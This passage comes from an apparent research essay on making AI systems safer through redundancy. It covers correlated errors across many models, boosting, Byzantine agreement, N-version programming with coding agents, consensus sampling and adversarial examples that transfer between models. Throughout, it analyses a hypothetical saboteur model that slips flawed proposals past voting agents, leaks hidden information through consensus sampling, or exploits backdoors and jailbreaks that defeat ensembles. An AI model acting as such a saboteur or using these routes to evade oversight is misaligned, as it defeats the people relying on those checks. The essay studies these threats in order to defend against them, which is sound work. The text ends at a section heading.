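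Pairwise correlations can't reveal β, as a small example shows. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, and two groups of three models get them wrong as follows:

| Kind of question | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Models 1 and 2 | Model 1 |
| 3 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 2 |
| 4 | Models 2 and 3 | Model 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time and any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is zero in group A and 25% in group B. A perfect router would always be right with group A, and right 75% of the time with group B.

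The results of a majority vote are the other way round. With group A, the majority is right only on the first kind of question, which is 25% of the time, and with group B it is right 75% of the time. So β limits how well a vote can do, but a low β doesn't guarantee that it will do well.

In larger groups, the correlation between models can be low even when some questions are too hard for all of them. Suppose that every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and that each model independently gets 10% of the rest wrong. The correlation between any two models is only about 0.31, but β never falls below 5%, however many models the group has.

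Chen found a pattern like this among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A simpler version of the calculation matched the real rate for pairs of models, but for the full group the real rate was about 2.5 times the predicted one. In programming, 18 models all failed on five of 63 hard problems.

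These counts are small, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a problem that every model gets wrong. Still, even a perfect router would have raised the score on the mathematics problems only from 83.6%, the best single model's result, to 94.8%. Practical routers may achieve little of that gain. In a separate test on an easier mix of questions, Chen's best router achieved 9% of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Chen asked a language model to choose, it sent every question to the model with the best overall record.

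The question format mattered a lot. On 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, there was none that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen asked 79 such questions without the answer options, all the models got the same ten wrong. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will probably guess right, which lowers β without helping a majority find the answer.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a group that writes a new answer instead of choosing among its members' answers, as the person did in Christiano's example about salt and sugar. Capability amplification depends on getting past the ceiling this way.

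### Why mixing model families achieves so little

Choosing models from different developers does reduce correlation somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, investigated why this hardly reduces the number of errors that two models share. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

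p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. Then both accept the same false claim in 4% + 5.8% = 9.8% of cases. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%.

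Gorbett and colleagues obtained their main results with probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of truth or falsehood. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some models that appeared only in the mixed pairs were less accurate than average, which offset part of the benefit. Even without those models, mixing families reduced shared errors by at most about one percentage point. Shared error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to test particular pairs than to choose by family.

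Such tests normally need known right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to catch some shared errors without them. They asked two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are as consistent as those of two correct models. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in their direct yes-or-no answers on three of the datasets.

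### When different models do help

Mixing models can help if they are about equally good. Chen compared repeated answers from the best available model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, with answers from six models of similar accuracy, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. With three answers on each side, the mixed group averaged 2.7 percentage points more accurate, and the gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across the 60 ways Chen split the data. On competition mathematics, where the mixed models' errors were more correlated, the gain was about 2 points and not statistically significant.

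The models in a majority vote need to be similarly accurate. When Chen formed every group of three from 15 models of varying quality, the majority vote scored on average 10 points lower than the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points lower on an easier one. Two weak models can outvote a strong one even if the models' errors are fairly independent.

Kohli's panel also looks better to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. Its 72% accuracy on MNLI matched the best judge's and was about 4.5 points above the average judge's. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation between judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make the panel worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2 and close roughly half the gap with independent voting.

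Errors seem to come closest to independence on narrow tasks, such as MAKER's single moves in the Towers of Hanoi. Across different models, errors come closest to independence on Chen's multiple-choice science questions, since at least one model answered each question correctly. The average correlation on those questions was still 0.25, which would limit a panel of any size to four effective votes.

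### Wrong answers and misbehaviour

These experiments counted wrong answers, which a benign agent can give while trying to help. They did not measure whether different models would misbehave on the same inputs. If misbehaviour comes from an accident in one company's training, other companies' models may not share it, and a group of models from different companies could be safer than the benchmarks suggest. But if it comes from common training data or methods, or from an argument that persuades all the models, a mixed group could be no safer than copies of one model.

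The benchmarks are more informative about the good agents in Christiano's scheme, because a good agent who approves a saboteur's proposal has made a wrong judgment. In the earlier model of three agents, if each good agent is fooled 10% of the time, a lone saboteur's proposal wins 7% of the time when the good agents' mistakes are independent. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, it would win about 8.2% of the time. Correlation does little harm in such a small group, which is encouraging for Christiano's original proposal, but it greatly reduces the benefit of adding voters.

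That estimate assumes that good agents would share mistakes about a saboteur's proposals as much as they share mistakes about ordinary sentences. But a saboteur would look for a proposal that fools as many agents as possible, whereas nobody wrote the sentences in Kohli's test to fool the judges.

The experiments are also far too small to measure rare misbehaviour. Chen found no joint failure in 130 questions, which only shows that β is probably below about 3%. Testers would need about three million random inputs without a joint failure to be 95% confident that a group misbehaves together on fewer than one input in a million. Even then, an attacker could look for an input that the random sample missed.

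## Boosting: training members to fail on different inputs

Models from different companies still share many errors, because nobody chose them to fail on different inputs. Boosting, a family of machine-learning methods, deliberately makes the members of a group differ in their errors by training each new member on the inputs that earlier ones got wrong. It therefore doesn't need their errors to be independent.

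Boosting grew out of a question from the late 1980s, when Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every problem that has a weak learner also has a strong one. A learner is an algorithm that takes examples with known answers and produces a classifier, a rule that answers yes or no on new inputs. A weak learner produces classifiers that do slightly better than guessing, while a strong learner can make the error as small as required.

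### Why retraining and voting falls short

The obvious approach is to run the weak learner many times on fresh examples and let the classifiers vote. Kearns (1988), in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, gave an example where this fails. The inputs are strings of five bits, and the right answer is yes if the first bit is 1. The learner begins with the rule that all five bits must be 1. When it sees a yes example with a 0 somewhere, it drops that bit from the rule, and it stops once the rule accepts more than half of the yes examples. These come in four kinds:

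| Yes example | Frequency |
|---|---|
| 10111 | 51% |
| 11011 | 24% |
| 11101 | 24% |
| 11110 | 1% |

About half the time, the learner draws 10111 first, drops the second bit and stops with a rule that accepts 51% of the yes examples. Nearly every run stops before drawing 11110, so nearly every classifier rejects that string, and a majority vote would too. The runs share this mistake even though their samples were independent. If the next run trained only on strings that earlier classifiers got wrong, it would draw 11110 immediately.

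### Schapire's three classifiers

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the answer to Kearns and Valiant's question is yes. His construction trains three classifiers:

1. Train classifier A on ordinary examples.
2. Train classifier B on a mixture in which A is right exactly half the time. To get each example, toss a coin, then draw ordinary examples until A gets one right (heads) or wrong (tails).
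3. Train classifier C only on examples where A and B disagree.
4. Take the majority vote of A, B and C.

If B copied A, it would be right on half of its mixture, which is no better than guessing. To beat chance, B has to learn something that A missed.

Suppose each classifier is wrong on 20% of its own training distribution, and all three then answer 1,000 ordinary inputs. A gets 200 wrong. B's mistakes could fall in various places, but the final result is the same:

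| Where B is wrong | A and B both wrong | A and B disagree | C wrong on those | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where A is right | 0 | 520 | 104 | 104 |
| Equally often in both groups | 40 | 320 | 64 | 104 |
| Only where A is wrong | 80 | 120 | 24 | 104 |

The more mistakes A and B share, the less often they disagree, which leaves C fewer chances to do harm. The two effects cancel exactly. In general, let α be each classifier's error and v the share of B's mixture on which A and B are both wrong. On ordinary inputs, both are wrong with probability 2αv, and they disagree with probability 3α − 2α² − 2v. C is wrong on a share α of the disagreements, so the majority's error is

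2αv + α(3α − 2α² − 2v) = 3α² − 2α³.

Three independent voters would have the same error. Schapire's formula is an upper bound when some classifiers do better than α.

The error falls further if each of the three classifiers is itself a majority of three, and so on. Starting from 40%, it falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 2.8% and then 0.24%, at which point the group contains up to 729 classifiers.

### AdaBoost

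Yoav Freund and Schapire later replaced the nested groups of three with a single sequence of classifiers. Their algorithm, AdaBoost, gives every training example a weight. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, describe a simplified version:

1. Give all the examples equal weight.
2. Train a classifier whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ.
3. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by √((1+2γ)/(1−2γ)), and divide the other weights by the same factor.
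4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.
5. After T rounds, take a majority vote.

When γ is 0.1, the factor is about 1.22. A classifier that was wrong on 40% of the weight is then wrong on exactly half of it, just as A is on B's mixture.

The proof that this works follows the weights as they would be without rescaling. Each round multiplies their total by at most √(1−4γ²). If the final majority gets an example wrong, at least half the classifiers got it wrong, so its weight has gone up at least as often as down and is no lower than at the start. The share of such examples therefore can't exceed (1−4γ²)^(T/2), which is at most

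exp(−2γ²T).

With γ = 0.1, this guarantees a training error below 1% after about 230 rounds.

The exponent is the same as in Hoeffding's bound for independent votes. That bound applied to every input, whereas this one limits only the share of training examples that the group gets wrong. With enough data, the result can carry over to new inputs from the same source, but an attacker's inputs don't come from that source.

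The full version of AdaBoost adjusts the factor to each classifier's actual error and gives better classifiers more weight, so nobody needs to know γ beforehand. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) reduces the number of training runs for some families of problems by having the learner work on bundles of inputs. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) handles guarantees with a more complicated, unknown form, but its learner must be very unlikely to fail on each run, because the risks add up as in any chain of calls. In ordinary boosting, developers can catch a bad run by testing the classifier on labelled examples and then retrain it.

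### Who supplies the labels?

Boosting needs correct labels to identify where earlier members failed. Without them, nobody can build B's mixture or update AdaBoost's weights. An overseer can see where A and B disagree without knowing which is right, but still has to supply the correct answers to train C.

Boosting needs labels only during training, so an overseer could spend a day on each one. This helps if the overseer can recognize failures with effort, but otherwise boosting makes matters worse. For example, an overseer who believes the saboteur's figure of 200 grams for sugar will mark the honest answer of 2 kilograms as a mistake, and boosting will then train later members to answer 200 grams.

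Finding rare failures also takes a lot of grading. If an agent misbehaves once in a million runs, an overseer has to grade about a billion runs to collect a thousand failures for the next member to learn from. Boosting is therefore much better suited to learners that are often wrong.

Even accidental, random labelling errors can do a lot of damage. With γ = 0.1, the weight of an example that every classifier gets wrong grows by a factor of 1.5 per round relative to one that every classifier gets right. After 20 rounds it counts about 3,300 times as much. If its label is wrong, the later classifiers concentrate on fitting that wrong label.

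Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that AdaBoost and many similar methods can fail completely at any nonzero rate of random label errors. Their counterexample has only four training examples, all with the answer yes, and two base classifiers that each read one coordinate. The first coordinate gives the right answer every time. But it gives a very confident answer on one example, so the booster's penalty is large whenever noise flips that example's label. To reduce the penalty, the booster shifts weight towards the second coordinate and ends up wrong on two of the four examples. Stopping training early doesn't prevent this.

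Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to linear separators (here, weighted votes) rather than to the training algorithm. This fits with Long and Servedio's point that boosters that arrange classifiers in a branching flowchart can tolerate random label errors at any rate η below one half.

Still, no booster that treats the learner as a black box can guarantee accuracy above 1−η. If an overseer mislabels 1% of examples at random, the guarantee is at most 99%, far from the one failure in a million that Christiano started with. Deliberately false labels are presumably worse than random ones, although Long and Servedio mention boosters that tolerate some malicious noise, at rates that depend on γ.

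### What remains after the easy examples

The learner must also beat chance on every reweighted set of examples. Kearns showed that beating chance on the original set isn't enough. In his example, 1% of cases are easy and the rest require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A learner can score 50.5% by getting the easy cases right and guessing on the others. Boosting then shifts weight onto the hard cases, where the learner can only guess, so it makes no further progress.

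This could easily happen with AI models. Boosting would put more and more weight on questions like the 17 mathematics problems that all 67 of Chen's models failed. It can continue only if training on such questions produces a model that does better on them. An overseer who can't recognize failures can't check whether the new model does better, because measuring accuracy on the reweighted examples also requires correct labels.

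Boosting can correct trainable errors that one model makes every time on a particular input, which a vote among copies cannot do, because a later member learns from that input. It helps little against misbehaviour that occurs at random on any input, where repeated runs and a vote work better.

### Boosting language models

Several groups have adapted boosting to language models, and all of their methods need a source of labels. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a series of weak models on easy questions with known answers. Each token in an answer has its own weight, and each new model concentrates on tokens that its predecessors got wrong. Random guessing is a poor baseline when a model chooses among thousands of tokens, so they require each new model's weighted error to be below the original model's error, and stop adding models when it isn't.

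The group then answers harder questions, and a stronger model learns from those answers. An overseer is in a similar position, with correct labels only for the easy questions. On harder questions, the group improved by up to 6% and the stronger model by up to 2.28%. The gains are modest, and the reweighting can't correct errors that appear only on hard questions.

Amin and colleagues focus on the prompts that a model fails. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and a checker keeps the correct answers. The failed prompts go to a weak labeller, which may be wrong most of the time. They prove that the model's error can still fall to any target if the labeller correctly answers at least some fixed share of any set of prompts. The proof also assumes a perfect checker and a model that can fit its training data exactly.

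They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with five rounds of training on school mathematics problems:

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 21.9% |
| All of the model's own answers | 15.3% |
| Only its correct answers | 37.1% |
| Correct answers, plus weak labels on random prompts | 42.0% |
| Correct answers, plus weak labels on failed prompts | 44.6% |

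Most of the improvement came from checking answers and adding outside labels. Concentrating on failed prompts added only 2.6 points, and in a similar test on programming problems it didn't improve test accuracy. Amin and colleagues point out that a labeller's success rate may fall sharply once only hard prompts remain. In their experiments, the labeller had a fixed budget of attempts, so it could try each prompt more often as fewer prompts failed.

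*LLMBoost* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) trains each model in a chain to correct its predecessor's wrong tokens instead of using reweighting. It reports an average improvement of 3.9%, again using known answers. In theory, the members could also learn from different teachers. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows how to boost predictors trained on small batches of reasoning from different sources, each of which has to help only with the examples that currently carry weight.

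### Boosting robustness

Boosting can also extend resistance to attack from a few inputs to nearly all of them. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) starts with a learner whose classifiers are accurate on ordinary inputs but resist tampering on only a small share β of them.

Let U(x) be the set of altered versions that an attacker may substitute for an input x. For images, it might contain every picture within some distance r of the original. A barely robust learner has to meet two conditions on every distribution of inputs it trains on:

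- On at least a share β of inputs x, its classifier gives the same answer to x and to every natural input that the attacker could turn into the same altered version as x.
- On unaltered inputs, its error is at most βε/2.

By the theorem, T = ln(2/ε)/β calls to such a learner are enough to build a system that an attacker can fool on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Both the learner and the final system may fail with some small probability. With β = 10% and a target of ε = 10%, this takes 30 calls to a learner with an ordinary error of at most 0.5%. A second layer of boosting raises the allowed error to β/6, or about 1.7%, regardless of ε.

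The method trains each new classifier on inputs where all the earlier ones lack robustness. When an input z arrives, the method checks the first classifier's answers on every natural input that an attacker could have altered into z. If those answers are all the same, the classifier returns that answer for z. Otherwise it abstains, and z goes to the next classifier. After T rounds, the share of inputs that no classifier covers is at most (1−β)^T, or 4.2% in the example.

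This is why the learner must resist larger alterations than the attacker can make. An attacker can move x up to a distance r to reach z, and the true original could be up to r from z in any other direction. A classifier that treats all the possible originals as equivalent must therefore be stable up to 2r from x.

Blum and colleagues prove that this stronger condition is necessary when β is at most one half. In one example, inputs come in pairs, one labeled yes and one labeled no, and only one of each pair ever occurs. An attacker can alter either input into the same midpoint. A learner that labels the midpoints at random resists attack on half the inputs, but it has learned nothing that boosting can use. If β is above one half, robustness within r is enough, and ordinary boosting works.

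In some respects this comes close to security amplification. It can reduce the share of inputs on which an attacker can break the system from 90% to 10%, and no permitted alteration works on the rest. The overseer also only needs to label unaltered inputs, which is much easier than recognizing attacks.

But the theorem measures the share of ordinary inputs that an attacker can exploit, while Christiano wanted attacks to be hard to find. An attacker who can choose the starting input may pick one from the remaining 10%. The defender also has to know which alterations are possible, and the right answer must stay the same under all of them. Those requirements are reasonable for small changes to a photograph's pixels, but nobody can list every way of phrasing a persuasive argument for sabotage.

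The count of 30 calls also leaves out the work of checking every possible original of each input, and an image has astronomically many. It's unclear whether real training methods would keep finding new inputs to protect each round. Blum and colleagues left that question to experiment, and attackers have since broken many practical defences that combine several models.

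## Redundancy against malicious members

Boosting assumes that every member of a group is trying to give the right answer, which isn't true of a saboteur or a hacked computer. Computer scientists have studied this case since about 1980 by assuming that a failed member does whatever harms the group most. They call such failures Byzantine, after a puzzle about the Byzantine army.

### The Byzantine generals

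Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, orders the others, the lieutenants, to attack or retreat. Any of them may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure that guarantees two things, whatever the traitors do:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
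- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

No such procedure exists for three generals if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

1. Lieutenant 2 is lying. The commander is then loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
2. The commander is the traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders.

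Lieutenant 1 can't tell which is true, so the only safe rule is always to obey the commander. Lieutenant 2 has to follow the same rule. If the commander is the traitor and sends them different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order twice and a false one once. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same decision.

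A group needs at least 3f+1 members to withstand f traitors. If 3f members were enough, three generals could each play the parts of f members of the larger group. One traitor among the three would control only f parts, so three generals could withstand a traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that a looser goal, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, requires just as many members.

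Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. The lieutenants can show each other their signed orders, and a commander who signed both "attack" and "retreat" can't deny it. Loyal lieutenants who have seen the same signed orders can apply the same rule, such as retreating when the orders conflict. According to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), 2f+1 computers are enough with digital signatures.

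Christiano's scheme uses three agents to withstand one saboteur. The argument that three generals are one too few to withstand a traitor depends on the traitor telling different members different things. It doesn't apply if ordinary software shows every message to all three agents and counts the votes, because a saboteur then can't send them conflicting messages.

### Running a service on several computers

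Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned the theory into a protocol fast enough for everyday use. Several computers, called replicas, run the same service, such as storing files. With 3f+1 replicas, of which up to f may be faulty, a request goes through five steps:

1. A client sends the request to one replica, the primary.
2. The primary gives the request a number, which fixes its place in the queue, and announces this to the others.
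3. The replicas tell one another what the primary announced, so that it can't give two requests the same number.
4. A replica that has received enough matching messages announces that it is ready. It carries out the request once 2f+1 replicas, which can include itself, are ready.
5. The client accepts a result when f+1 replicas have returned it, since at least one of them must be honest.

If the primary seems to have failed, another replica takes over.

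The protocol needs 3f+1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. Faulty replicas may never reply, so the protocol must be able to proceed with only 2f+1 replies. The f silent replicas might be honest but slow, in which case f of the replies could come from faulty replicas. The other f+1 replies would be honest, just enough to outnumber the faulty ones.

A file system that Castro and Liskov built this way was only 3% slower than an ordinary one. It needs much more hardware, though, because tolerating one faulty replica takes four computers and tolerating two takes seven. Each replica must also read the data it works on, so a single dishonest replica can leak that data.

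*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) added regular repairs, even for replicas that seem healthy. The service can then survive any number of failures over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas fail within a short period, which can be a few minutes.

The protocol assumes that no more than f replicas fail, but does not ensure this. Suppose an attacker can break into each of four replicas with probability 1%, independently. The attacker breaks into two or more with probability 0.06%, so replication makes the service about 17 times safer. But if all four run the same software and one exploit works on all of them, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time, just as with a single computer.

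For this reason, Castro and Liskov recommended that each replica have its own service implementation, operating system, root password and administrator. In 2002 they added that replication helps little when failures are strongly correlated. Their software could tolerate bugs that affect replicas at random, but not a bug that affects all of them at once.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Voting among separately written programs, the practice Eckhardt and Lee analysed, is called N-version programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

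Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

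Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so working at separate universities hadn't prevented students from making the same mistakes.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students fiercely criticized the experiment. Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Another critic thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had not tested for independence in their own experiments. A NASA-led study of 20 programs,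 whose team included one of the critics, had tested for independence and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument.

Voting still reduced failures in their experiment, and they never claimed it was useless. A vote among three programs failed about 40 times per million tests on average, compared with 702 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once per million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

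Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. They made 69 attempts, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. The results on a million further tests were:

| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
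| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | about 40 | 131 |

The AI agents' programs were better individually but did worse when combined by voting. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of the total, but two correct programs would outvote it. Most of the other failures seem to come from one mistake that many agents made, in all three languages. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake was so common that programs with it could outvote a correct one. Nearly a third of all possible groups of three failed on at least one test, and the worst group failed 419 times.

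Other programming tasks show a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 12 models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Varying the prompt style barely helped. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest the specification allowed, and an attacker would probably try those first.

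### What agreement leaves undecided

A Byzantine protocol gets honest members who compute the same thing to agree on one answer, but it doesn't decide which of several defensible answers is good. Castro and Liskov's replicas must be deterministic, so honest ones always return the same result, whereas two of Christiano's honest agents may design different bridges. A protocol could ensure that both agents see the same proposals and count the same votes, but they would still have to judge the proposals themselves.

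Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They found "bad plan" hard to define and didn't try. They argued instead that a few traitors can swing a vote between attack and retreat only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This argument applies to a saboteur who breaks a tie between two bridge designs from honest members, but not to one who proposes a third design with a hidden flaw.

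Developers could give every copy of a language model the same random numbers so that the copies' answers match exactly. A Byzantine protocol could then protect against a hacker who controls one server. But the copies would also make the same random errors, so a vote would no longer correct those errors.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reach agreement just by talking. Each agent was given a random starting number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds of discussion to settle on a number that one of the honest agents had started with. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models tested, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67% of the time and the smaller one 16%. Just warning the larger model that malicious agents might be present reduced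 its success rate from 75% to 59%.

Real traitors reduced it further, mostly by preventing the group from finishing. They rarely got the group to settle on an invalid answer, which would be a more dangerous failure. Both models are small, and current frontier models might do much better. But ordinary software could solve the version without traitors in one round, for example by choosing the smallest number, so it makes little sense to leave this part of the job to conversation.

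Experiments can also use malicious members that choose their lies less carefully than a capable saboteur would. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), for example, the malicious agents insert advertisements into answers and change numbers at random.

### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling, the method from Kalai and colleagues that compares the probabilities models assign to an output, doesn't need the models to agree on one answer. Its simplest version takes the middle of three probabilities for every possible output, but nobody knows how to do this efficiently. The practical algorithm draws answers one at a time. It takes k models, of which at least s should be safe, though nobody needs to know which:

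1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate how likely each model was to give exactly that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with the resulting probability.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, and s is 2. The safe models usually write one of three good answers, A, B or C, and the malicious model always writes sabotage:

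| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Malicious model | Chance of acceptance if drawn | Chance of being the output in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 39.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 59.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sabotage | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

For answer A, the two lowest probabilities are 0% and 40%, which average 20%. All three average 33.3%, so the algorithm accepts A 60% of the time. The corresponding averages for sabotage are 0.1% and 33.4%, so it accepts sabotage about one time in 330. With R set to 10, the algorithm returns A 89% of the time, abstains 10.6% of the time and returns sabotage 0.44% of the time. Picking a model at random would return sabotage 33% of the time.

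Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. Here the limit is 10 × 0.1% = 1%, whatever the malicious model does. They show that the algorithm behaves as if it drew R answers from the safe models and let an adversary choose one of them or none, so the adversary can pick the worst of the ten but can't add an answer of its own.

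This safety guarantee holds even if the safe models have no overlap, but the algorithm may then never answer. With two safe models out of three, each round produces an answer with probability at least half their overlap, which is 40.1% in the example. B and C are good answers, but the algorithm always rejects them because only one model would have written them. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, the one model with a brilliant answer could also be the malicious one. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that records what happens after failed rounds to identify unsafe models.

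Overlap can shrink quickly as answers get longer. If two models' distributions overlap by 99% at each word, their overlap on a 500-word answer can be as low as 0.7%. The algorithm might then need about 700 rounds to answer 90% of the time, and the limit on risk would rise to 700 times the safe models' risk. That might be tolerable if the safe models fail one time in a billion, but not if they fail one time in a thousand. The method works better for yes-or-no decisions and other short, tightly specified answers.

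Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, while a third hid a fake credit card number in each of its own. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one round and on none when allowed four. But both ordinary sources used the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the experiment didn't test the method's main weakness.

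A malicious model can also pass on a little information by influencing which safe answer the system gives. The limit is log₂(R+1) bits per answer, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. Over the 86,400 calls in Christiano's day-long system, this could add up to about 37 kilobytes, enough for a long message.

The guarantee also depends on having enough models that are safe on the given prompt. The method is therefore well suited to defending against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in one model, because the other models probably won't respond to it. It is much less useful against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because some of them work on many models. In a talk in November 2025, Kalai guessed that jailbreaks might succeed 5% of the time against current models. At that rate, with R set to 10, the guarantee would allow the combined system to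 fail half the time.

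## Adversarial examples that transfer, and defences built from ensembles

An attack that reliably breaks one copy of a model breaks every copy, but it might not break a separately trained model. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly with image classifiers, which assign labels such as "dog" or "car" to pictures.

An adversarial example here is an altered picture that a classifier mislabels, though a person often can't see the change. Researchers usually limit the size of the alteration, commonly to a change of at most 8 in each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255.

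The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with showing in 2013 that adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools others. Many examples fooled networks with a different number of layers, and networks trained on different pictures.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer among five kinds of model that read handwritten digits. They trained five models of each kind, each on a separate set of 10,000 images. Among logistic regression models, which add up weighted pixel values, more than 94% of the adversarial examples made for one model fooled the others. Among neural networks, at least 49% did.

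Examples also transferred from one kind of model to another. A decision tree, which works differently from logistic regression, mislabelled 87% of the examples made for logistic regression. Transfer even worked on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which mislabelled 96% and 89% of the altered images.

Papernot and colleagues then had five models, one of each kind, vote. Examples made for the logistic regression model alone fooled the vote 44% of the time. The neural network alone would have done better than the vote, since at most 38% of the examples made for any member fooled it. The alterations were large, up to a quarter of the range from black to white, so subtler ones would probably transfer less often.

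According to the survey, a picture altered so that one model calls a dog a car will often fool a second model too, but the second model will seldom answer "car". This should make voting more effective, since the models' wrong answers will often differ. But it applies to examples made for a single model, and an attacker who knows the whole group can look for a picture that fools every member in the same way.

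### Why models share weaknesses

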